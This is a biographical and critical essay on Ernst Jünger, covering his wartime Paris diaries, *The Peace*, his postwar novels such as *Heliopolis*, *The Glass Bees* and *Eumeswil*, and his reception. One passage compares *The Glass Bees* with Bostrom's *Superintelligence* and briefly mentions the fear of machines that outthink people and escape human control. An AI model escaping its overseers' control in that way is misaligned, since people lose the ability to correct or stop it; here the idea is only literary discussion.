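The army called Jünger up in 1939 and soon made him a captain. He spent the first winter of the war on the fortified western border, where he won another Iron Cross for rescuing a wounded man. In April 1941 his regiment moved to Paris, and he joined the staff of the German military commander at the Hotel Majestic. His official job was to censor mail, but he also wrote secret reports for his superiors on the army's quarrels with the SS, the Gestapo and the German embassy.

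The worst of these quarrels concerned hostages. In October 1941, after members of the resistance had shot the German commandant of Nantes, the occupiers executed forty-eight hostages in reprisal. Jünger's memorandum *Zur Geiselfrage* goes through such shootings and their consequences case by case. He also translated the last letters of the men shot for the Nantes attack. One of the best-known passages in his diary describes his farewell to General Otto von Stülpnagel, the military commander, who resigned in early 1942 after disputes with Berlin over the reprisals.

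Off duty, Jünger could walk about the city in civilian clothes. He went to the salon of the American heiress Florence Gould and met Picasso, Jean Cocteau and many other artists and writers. In December 1941 the novelist Louis-Ferdinand Céline told him he was astonished that German soldiers were not shooting, hanging and exterminating the Jews. Jünger was appalled, and compared such men to iron machines that keep to their course until somebody breaks them. In June 1942 he saw three young girls wearing the yellow star, which the Germans had just forced on the Jews of occupied France, and wrote that he was ashamed of his uniform. He also passed on warnings of coming deportations when he judged the risk acceptable, and some Jews survived because of them.

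At the end of 1942, on a mission to the Caucasus, Jünger heard a general describe the massacres around Kiev. He also heard talk of trains that carried Jews into tunnels filled with gas. He noted the tunnels as a rumour but did not doubt that murder was taking place on a huge scale. He wrote that he now felt disgust at the uniforms, medals and weapons whose splendour he had once loved.

Still, he stayed in uniform, and many readers find the diaries too calm. Bousquet thinks Jünger seems at times almost indifferent to the war around him. Cocteau joked that under the occupation some people had dirty hands and some had clean hands, but Jünger had no hands. Critics most often cite a 1944 passage in which he watches an air raid from the roof of the Hotel Raphael with a glass of burgundy in his hand. He wrote that the city with "its red towers and spires lay in stupendous beauty", and compared it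 to a flower at the moment of deadly fertilization.

The joke is a little unfair to a man who warned people about deportations, but the criticism of the rooftop passage is justified. Jünger was usually under the shellfire he described in *Storm of Steel*, whereas on the roof he was enjoying the look of bombs that were falling on other people. Neaman reports the complaint that Jünger posed as a dandy while others suffered, but still considers the diaries indispensable as a first-hand record of occupied Paris. Much of their value comes from Jünger's habit of noting everything without comment, which also makes them chilling.

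In his diaries from the end of the war, Jünger was struck by how bourgeois Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, had been, and he wrote that evil in the modern world shows itself in the ordinary actions of "a bureaucrat behind a desk". Neaman notes that this came about fifteen years before Arendt made the same idea famous. In *The Worker*, Jünger had expected the age of total organisation to produce a heroic type of man, but he now saw that clerks could keep it running. He still wrote relatively little about the murder of the Jews, and when he did mention it he tended to compare it with something else, such as the suffering of German refugees from the Sudetenland.

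### *The Peace*, the July plot and the publishing ban

During the occupation Jünger wrote *The Peace*, an essay addressed to the youth of Europe. He meant the Allies to read it once Germans had overthrown Hitler. It proposes a European federation, with Switzerland and the United States as possible models. He wanted no single nation to carry the blame for the war. He also thought a constitution would not hold Europe together without a return to Christianity.

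In 1947 Jünger told Armin Mohler, later his secretary, that "Total Mobilization" was just the flip side of *The Peace*. The two have something in common, since he already thought in the early 1930s that technology was breaking down the borders between nations. But in *The Worker* he had treated Christianity as one of the things technology was bound to destroy, whereas in *The Peace* he looked to Christianity to save Europe.

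According to his diary, Jünger finished revising the essay on 9 November 1943, and illegal typescripts circulated in Germany towards the end of the war. Bousquet cites an Amsterdam edition of 1945, while other accounts date the first authorised edition, also from Amsterdam, to 1948. Both can be right, because unauthorised printings began in 1945. By then the essay had lost its purpose, since the Germans had not overthrown Hitler and the Allies were unwilling to share out the guilt. Federal plans for Europe were common after the war, and Neaman judges that this one played no major part in the debate.

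Some of the officers plotting against Hitler had read Jünger's essay *The Peace* early. On the evening of 5 June 1944 Jünger discussed it with Hans Speidel, Field Marshal Rommel's chief of staff, at Rommel's headquarters west of Paris. He drove home around midnight, as the Allied invasion fleet was approaching Normandy. Carl-Heinrich von Stülpnagel, Otto's cousin and successor, was deeply involved in the conspiracy, and through him Jünger knew several of the others. Jünger took no part in the attempt to kill Hitler on 20 July 1944, and he had kept far enough away from the plotters to escape arrest when the SS investigated the Paris command afterwards. His friend Friedrich Hielscher later claimed that Hitler had given orders to leave him alone.

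The army discharged him later in 1944. Some accounts call the discharge dishonourable, while others say only that the army dismissed him. The milder version fits better with his next role, commanding the *Volkssturm*, the last-ditch militia, in his village near Hanover.

In January 1944 the authorities arrested Jünger's elder son, Ernst, a naval cadet, after someone denounced him for talking against the government. Jünger went to Berlin to plead for him, wearing his Pour le Mérite prominently. The navy released the boy on condition that he prove himself at the front. He died on 29 November 1944, aged eighteen, near the marble quarries of Carrara in Italy. Jünger never found out whether the enemy or the SS had shot him. Neaman finds that the diaries' cold tone gives way only in the entries about his son's death.

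After the war Jünger refused to go before a denazification tribunal, which examined what Germans had done under Hitler. He had never joined the party and would probably have been treated leniently, but he did not accept that the victors should be the ones to judge. The British, who governed the region where he lived, banned him from publishing. The ban lapsed when he moved to Ravensburg in the French zone, and in 1949 he published the wartime diaries as *Strahlungen* ("Radiations").

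### Did he help Hitler?

People were still arguing in 1982 about whether Jünger had helped Hitler rise, and demonstrators in Frankfurt protested against his Goethe Prize. *Slate* published Clive James's essay *Ernst Jünger* under the same question, "Did he help Hitler rise?" The literary scholar Andreas Huyssen argued in 1993 that Jünger's writing had made Nazism highly attractive. He thought *Storm of Steel* could serve as a model for a hierarchical society that had left democracy and bourgeois comfort behind. Tooze has no doubt that many of the more intellectual Nazis believed they were putting Jünger's vision into practice.

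It is harder to show that the books won Hitler any extra support. Neaman says the Nazis took the title of "Total Mobilization" as a slogan and ignored the rest of the essay. *The Worker* came out after the Nazis had become the largest party in the Reichstag, so it cannot have helped them get there. The case is stronger for the war books and the journalism. A reader who had learned from them to despise parliament and admire dictatorship had fewer reasons to resist Hitler, though nobody knows how many such readers there were.

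Jünger's defenders point to his refusals, and Bourneuf (2004), in *Jünger et le Journal de guerre*, finds great suffering in the war diary and sets it against Jünger's reputation as a forerunner of Nazism. The refusals after 1933 show that Jünger wanted no part in the regime and took some risks to stay out of it. But they are evidence about the man, and most of them came too late to change the effect of his earlier books. He had spent the 1920s attacking the parliamentary system, which had given Germans a peaceful way to remove a bad government.

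## Postwar essays and novels, Wilflingen and the honours, 1949–1998

From December 1948 to July 1950, Jünger lived in Ravensburg, a small town near Lake Constance, where he finished his first postwar novel in a four-room flat above an electrician's shop. Schwarzbauer's *Auch scheint mir das Klima zur Arbeit zu behagen* quotes a report in *Der Spiegel* that he attracted a daily average of seven female admirers and two and a half journalists. In *The Worker* he had wanted people to merge with their machines. After the war he took the dominance of machines for granted and wrote mostly about how a person might stay free among them.

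### The phonophore

The novel was *Heliopolis*, set in a future Mediterranean city where two rulers fight for power. Almost every adult carries a phonophore, a thin case worn in the left breast pocket with a finger's width showing. The hero, an officer called Lucius, has the gold model, the *Allsprecher* or universal communicator, and lists its functions for a friend. It gives the time, the weather, his position and directions to any place. It replaces his identity card, passport and chequebook, pays his fares, and in an emergency sends his location to the rescue services. He can call any other phonophore on earth except the secret numbers of the government, army and police. He can also use it to get the news, lectures, concerts and every book the central archive has recorded.

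In *iPhone4 or iPhonophore?*, Simon Friedrich translates the passage and credits Jünger with conceiving the iPhone. The passage predicts the phone's functions remarkably well. Lucius even says that no single item is special and that the achievement lies in combining them all in one apparatus, which is a fair description of a smartphone. But Jünger left out the screen and the camera, so everything reaches Lucius as sound. This is an odd omission for an author who had written so much about photography.

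The bigger difference between the phonophore and a real phone is who controls it. Its metal shows the owner's rank, and nobody can buy the gold model. The authorities have recently taken phonophores away from the Parsis, a minority in the city, which also strips them of their civil rights. Citizens vote by phonophore and a machine counts the answers at once, but only a few people may ask the questions. In most countries today, anyone with the money can buy the same phone as a minister and use it to address the public. Jünger was more accurate about dependence, since a person who pays and proves his identity by phone is in serious trouble if someone cuts him off.

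Writers disagree about the date of the device. Assheuer has Jünger imagining the *Allsprecher* in 1951, and another post on Friedrich's site, *Wie Ernst Jünger erst das iPhone erfand*, gives both 1949 and 1948. Schwarzbauer reports that Jünger noted on the back of the novel's title page that he had begun the book on 10 January 1947 and finished it on 14 March 1949. It came out that autumn, so 1951 is too late and 1949 is right, though he may well have written the passage in 1948.

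### Over the line

In 1950 Jünger contributed an essay, "Over the Line" (*Über die Linie*), to a volume for Heidegger's sixtieth birthday. He argued that nihilism, which people wrongly equated with chaos, could coexist with order. In his view, traditional values hinder smooth organisation, so an organisation can work more completely as they weaken. An army that has lost its traditions will serve anyone who takes control of it. According to Bousquet, Jünger told readers looking for nihilists to consider a meeting of doctors, technicians or finance officials as well as a gang of bombers. Even at the great sites of extermination, he wrote, there was "sobriety, hygiene and strict order to the last".

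In 1932 he had expected a new order to end nihilism, but he now saw that nihilism could be perfectly orderly. His example is partly wrong, though. The deportation trains ran to a timetable and clerks kept lists. But although the murderers called what they were doing "hygiene", survivors describe camps full of filth, typhus and arbitrary violence.

Jünger still believed that nihilism would end by running its course. He thought that it keeps reducing the world until it reaches a zero point, where the movement reverses, and that the world was just then passing this point. Bousquet finds hardly any evidence for this in the essay. Heidegger replied in 1955, for Jünger's own sixtieth birthday, with *Über "die Linie"*. *Über* can mean "about" as well as "over", and Heidegger wanted to think about the line before anyone claimed to have crossed it. He also still objected that the will to power offered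 no way across.

In a 1981 interview Jünger admitted that he had been too hopeful. After the defeat, he said, he had thought that the head of the snake was already over the line and the body would soon follow, but "we are still far from it". Towards the end of his life he was talking about the twenty-third century, so nothing that happened in his lifetime could have counted against the prediction.

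### *The Glass Bees*

*The Glass Bees* (1957) is Jünger's best-known novel about technology. Its narrator, Captain Richard, is a former cavalryman who later inspected tanks and now has no work or money. An old comrade finds him an opening with Giacomo Zapparoni, who makes robots for factories, households and films. Zapparoni's engineers sometimes leave, and he wants a man who will deal with them before they give away his secrets. Richard dislikes the idea but goes to the interview.

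He finds a surprisingly old-fashioned house on the site of a Cistercian abbey, and an old man whose eyes look slightly artificial. Zapparoni starts with war, the one subject Richard knows, and soon has him contradicting himself. He then says he has other business and sends Richard to wait in the garden, warning him to beware of the bees.

Richard sees through binoculars that some of the bees are made of glass. They work much faster than real bees and empty each flower completely, and their hive reminds him of an automatic telephone exchange. He admires them until he thinks about the flowers, which real bees pollinate as they feed but glass bees only drain of nectar. Wherever the glass bees drive out the real ones, he expects failed harvests and "ultimately a desert", with bees disappearing like whales and horses.

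He then notices severed ears lying around a pond. He thinks of calling the police, but Zapparoni is powerful enough to put the blame on him. He also remembers a day in childhood when his gang was beating up a boy and he pointed out that the boy's nose was bleeding. The gang beat him for it, then the boy's friends did, and then his father did when he got home. He examines one of the ears and decides it is artificial. This makes him angrier, because somebody has gone to great trouble to mock the human body, and he smashes one of the machines with a golf club.

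Zapparoni comes back and explains that the ears belonged to his robot actors and were a test, which Richard has failed. He then offers Richard a different post, a kind of arbitrator's job that calls for fine moral judgement, and he accepts. On the way home Richard buys his wife Teresa a red dress. They go out to dinner, and he begins to forget the garden.

Richard bases his case against machines on the claim that "human perfection and technical perfection are incompatible." He says that technical perfection aims at what can be calculated, while human perfection aims at what cannot. His example is the horse, whose strength engineers turned into a unit, horsepower, that they could add up and divide. Soon nobody needed the horse. Richard thinks that the mind responsible for the ears wants to do the same with people, and he already finds the men around him "more mechanical, more calculable" than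 they used to be. Law & Liberty's *Glass Bees in a Vanishing Garden* connects this argument with *The Perfection of Technology*, by Jünger's brother Friedrich Georg, who thought that technology becomes perfect when it reaches the limits of its own methods. In *The Worker*, Jünger had looked forward to that point because he expected lasting order to follow, but in Zapparoni's garden, where technology has nearly reached it, the flowers are dying.

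The bees are a good argument that a machine that perfects one measurable result, such as litres of nectar a day, can ruin things nobody thought to measure. This is a more modest claim than Richard's, and it does not imply that people get worse whenever their tools improve. Astronomers have had steadily better telescopes for four centuries and are no worse as human beings. The cavalry also offered little refuge from calculation, since it drilled men and horses to move as units.

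German reviewers in 1957 were cool towards the story. Elliot Neaman collects their verdicts in *A Dubious Past* (1999). Günther Oliass thought technology did not replace human nature in the way Jünger supposed, and that he was dreaming up "romantic constructions". Wolfgang Schwerbrock called the story artificial, and Günther Block complained that Jünger had resorted to allegory because he could not portray technology realistically. Block had a point, since Jünger never explains how the bees find a flower or what powers them.

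By the end of the century the same book looked prophetic. The science fiction writer Bruce Sterling, introducing the New York Review Books edition of 2000, found its speculations "so prescient as to be uncanny" and compared Zapparoni to a cross between Bill Gates and Walt Disney. The machines were no more realistic than before, but readers had got used to companies like Zapparoni's. Pettman (2018), in *Just Another Manic Monad*, is most persuasive about the firm. Its personnel files resemble police dossiers, it owns whatever its craftsmen invent, and work there hardly ever stops. He admits that the robot film stars seem dated now that computers can draw them, though Richard foresees entertainment that will need only light and words. The bees have proved a less accurate forecast. An article in *Law & Liberty* opens with MIT engineers building robot insects, but a main purpose of such work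 is pollination, which Zapparoni's bees don't do.

An essay in The Philosophical Salon compares the novel with *Superintelligence* (2014), in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom warns that machines could make people obsolete, as cars did horses. The United States had about 26 million horses in 1915 and 2 million by the early 1950s. The essay treats Richard's worry as the same as Bostrom's, and their worries are nearly the same where the horses are concerned. But Bostrom mainly fears machines that outthink people and escape their control, whereas the glass bees aren't clever and do exactly what Zapparoni wants. They are frightening because he owns them and nobody can stop him from using them.

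A 2023 essay on the novel in Public Discourse, written in response to ChatGPT, recommends a "Jüngerian strategy" of judging each technology by whether it helps people to flourish. Most of the parallels it draws are with smartphones and social media. The novel's closest parallel to a chatbot is a minor episode in which a young man falls in love with a robot actress and kills himself because she cannot love him back. Zapparoni's managers express their regret and hint that she might have been able to respond after all. The episode satirises a company that sees a death as an opportunity to advertise, and this satire has aged better than the bees.

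Both Public Discourse and Law & Liberty take Richard as a guide to resisting technology, and neither mentions that he accepts the job. The ending makes him harder to use as a guide, because he says that admiring such machines leads to destruction, and by the evening he is working for the man who makes them. The novel supports two readings of this. Jünger may have meant that a decent man can do some good inside such a firm, or that a man who needs money will talk himself into anything.

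### The time wall and the world state

*At the Time Wall* (1959), which Jünger wrote as a companion to *The Worker*, replaces the image of a line from his 1950 essay with that of a wall. Nuclear weapons and the discovery of the structure of DNA had convinced him that something larger than a political era was ending. People could now destroy life on earth or alter their own heredity, and he did not think the modern European idea of history as a story made by human beings could account for such powers. He described the change in mythical terms, with technology as the work of Titans and the earth as a being that might throw mankind off. He left open whether people would get over the wall.

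The novelist Hermann Hesse, who shared Jünger's fears, wrote in 1960 that he did not care whether the forecasts were correct, since he had spent fruitful days with the book. That is probably the best way to read it. Jünger was early in seeing genetics and the bomb as one problem, but nobody can test his claims about what the earth will tolerate from the Titans.

In *The World State* (1960), Jünger argued that technology had already united the planet and that nation-states had become an anachronism. A world state, he thought, would only give political form to an order that already existed in practice. He did not see the rivalry between the two superpowers as a strong objection. In *La rebeldía sutil*, Heredero Campo (2025) notes that Jünger adopted Alexis de Tocqueville's idea that America and Russia were both moving towards centralised power, America by liberal means and Russia by despotic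 means.

Jünger was right that technology had outgrown national borders, but states have managed to share it without forming a single government. They agree on radio frequencies and air traffic rules by treaty, and each keeps its own army. The United Nations had about a hundred members in 1960 and has 193 now. The essay is also hard to reconcile with "Over the Line", where Jünger had attacked the modern state as a Leviathan that tricks young men into dying for it. Bousquet points out that he nevertheless wrote warmly of the coming world state. Such a state might fight no wars because it would have no neighbours, but its subjects would also have no other country to escape to.

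### The forest-goer and the anarch

In *Der Waldgang* (1951), Jünger's answer to the Leviathan was the forest-goer (*Waldgänger*), named after the medieval Icelandic outlaws who took to the woods. The forest-goer resists an overpowering state from within. His forest is mainly an inner one, where he overcomes his fear of death, the state's best means of controlling him. He understands the technical world and lives in it, but refuses to become one of its automatic parts. He may be the only voter who says no in a plebiscite that the government is certain to win. Jünger, who in the 1920s had told nationalists not to vote at all, valued that vote even though it changed nothing, because it showed that one person was still judging for himself.

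The anarch, who stays inwardly free while outwardly conforming to any regime, appears in *Eumeswil* (1977), a novel set in a city-state after some great catastrophe. The narrator, Martin Venator, is a historian who works nights as a steward in the citadel of the tyrant, known as the Condor. In the 1993 English edition, he introduces himself as politically "reliable if not especially committed" and good for third prize at athletics. The Condor has sensitive ears and dislikes the hard consonants in "Martin", so Venator answers to "Manuel". He wears a striped linen suit and a ridiculous little cap, and carries a phonophore with a narrow silver stripe to mark his rank. None of this affects him inwardly, because he obeys the Condor without respecting him.

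The forest-goer is in conflict with society and risks his life, while the anarch avoids the conflict and treats society as a game whose rules he knows. Heredero Campo cites the French writer Alain de Benoist, who says that the forest-goer withdraws sideways and the anarch rises above history. Jünger also distinguished the anarch from the anarchist, who remains tied to authority because he needs one to fight. He compared the anarchist to a pedestrian who shows his contempt for traffic lights by ignoring them and gets run over.

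Much of this comes from Max Stirner, the German philosopher who argued in *The Ego and Its Own* (1844) that the individual owes nothing to God, the state or mankind. Bernd Laska, a Stirner specialist, objects that Jünger turned Stirner's egoist into an aristocrat and so made him harmless. Heredero Campo thinks that Jünger deepened and updated Stirner's ideas.

Laska's complaint seems right about the politics, since a tyrant has little to fear from a man who despises him in private but serves him obediently. The anarch's freedom is also hard to tell from compliance, because other people have only his word for it, whereas a forest-goer who votes no or hides a fugitive has done something they can see and perhaps copy. Jünger himself had been a little of both in occupied Paris. He warned people of the deportations, which a consistent anarch would have had no reason to do.

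Venator spends much of his spare time at the Luminar, a machine that shows him scenes from the past. Assheuer calls it a cinema of the past and thinks Venator uses it as a drug against melancholy. Venator also uses it for research, in a citadel whose archives he thinks nothing could surpass. If Jünger predicted anything with the Luminar, it was the searchable digital archive, which lets historians call up from home documents that once took months of travel to consult. But Venator can also watch events from long before the invention of film as though he were there. No archive has footage of them, and a computer that produces such scenes today has to make them up. Better engineering was enough to make the phonophore real, but it can't produce a real Luminar because the necessary evidence was lost when the witnesses died.

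### Wilflingen and the honours

Jünger moved to Wilflingen, a village in Upper Swabia, in July 1950 and stayed for the rest of his life. He lived briefly in the Stauffenberg family's castle, then in their old forester's house across the road. His publisher Klett brought out a ten-volume collected edition in the early 1960s. It included *The Worker*, out of print since the war, which he reissued in 1964 with its text essentially unchanged. His decision not to revise it, even after writing *The Glass Bees*, is significant because he had repeatedly rewritten *Storm of Steel*.

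West Germany gave Jünger its Grand Merit Cross in 1959, and he received the Schiller Memorial Prize in 1974, but the award of Frankfurt's Goethe Prize in 1982 caused a scandal. The Greens on the city council objected that he had helped prepare the way for fascism, and demonstrators gathered outside the ceremony. MSZ's *Goethe Prize for Ernst Jünger* (1982), a Marxist polemic, attacked the people giving the prize, arguing that democratic politicians choose writers to suit their policies and had courted Günter Grass and Heinrich Böll while reform was in fashion. The theory fits Frankfurt, which had a Christian Democratic mayor, better than Bonn, where the Social Democrat Helmut Schmidt was still chancellor that summer.

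Two years later, aged eighty-nine, Jünger went to Verdun with Chancellor Helmut Kohl and President François Mitterrand to commemorate the dead of the First World War. By some accounts he said there that the German ideology of war had been a calamitous mistake. If so, it was a rare admission, since Bousquet says he always refused to disown any of his earlier writings in public.

Jünger was often better received in France than in Germany, and Mitterrand was among his admirers there. Julien Hervier translated his work and published a book of conversations with him, and the philosopher Gilles Deleuze drew on *The Glass Bees*. French readers could enjoy the Paris diaries as a cultivated enemy's portrait of their own writers without having to decide what his journalism had done to the Weimar Republic, a question Germans asked each time he won a prize.

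Jünger became a Catholic in 1996, at the age of 101, and died two years later in hospital at Riedlingen, near Wilflingen. The forester's house is now a museum that holds his library of more than nine thousand books and his beetle collection.
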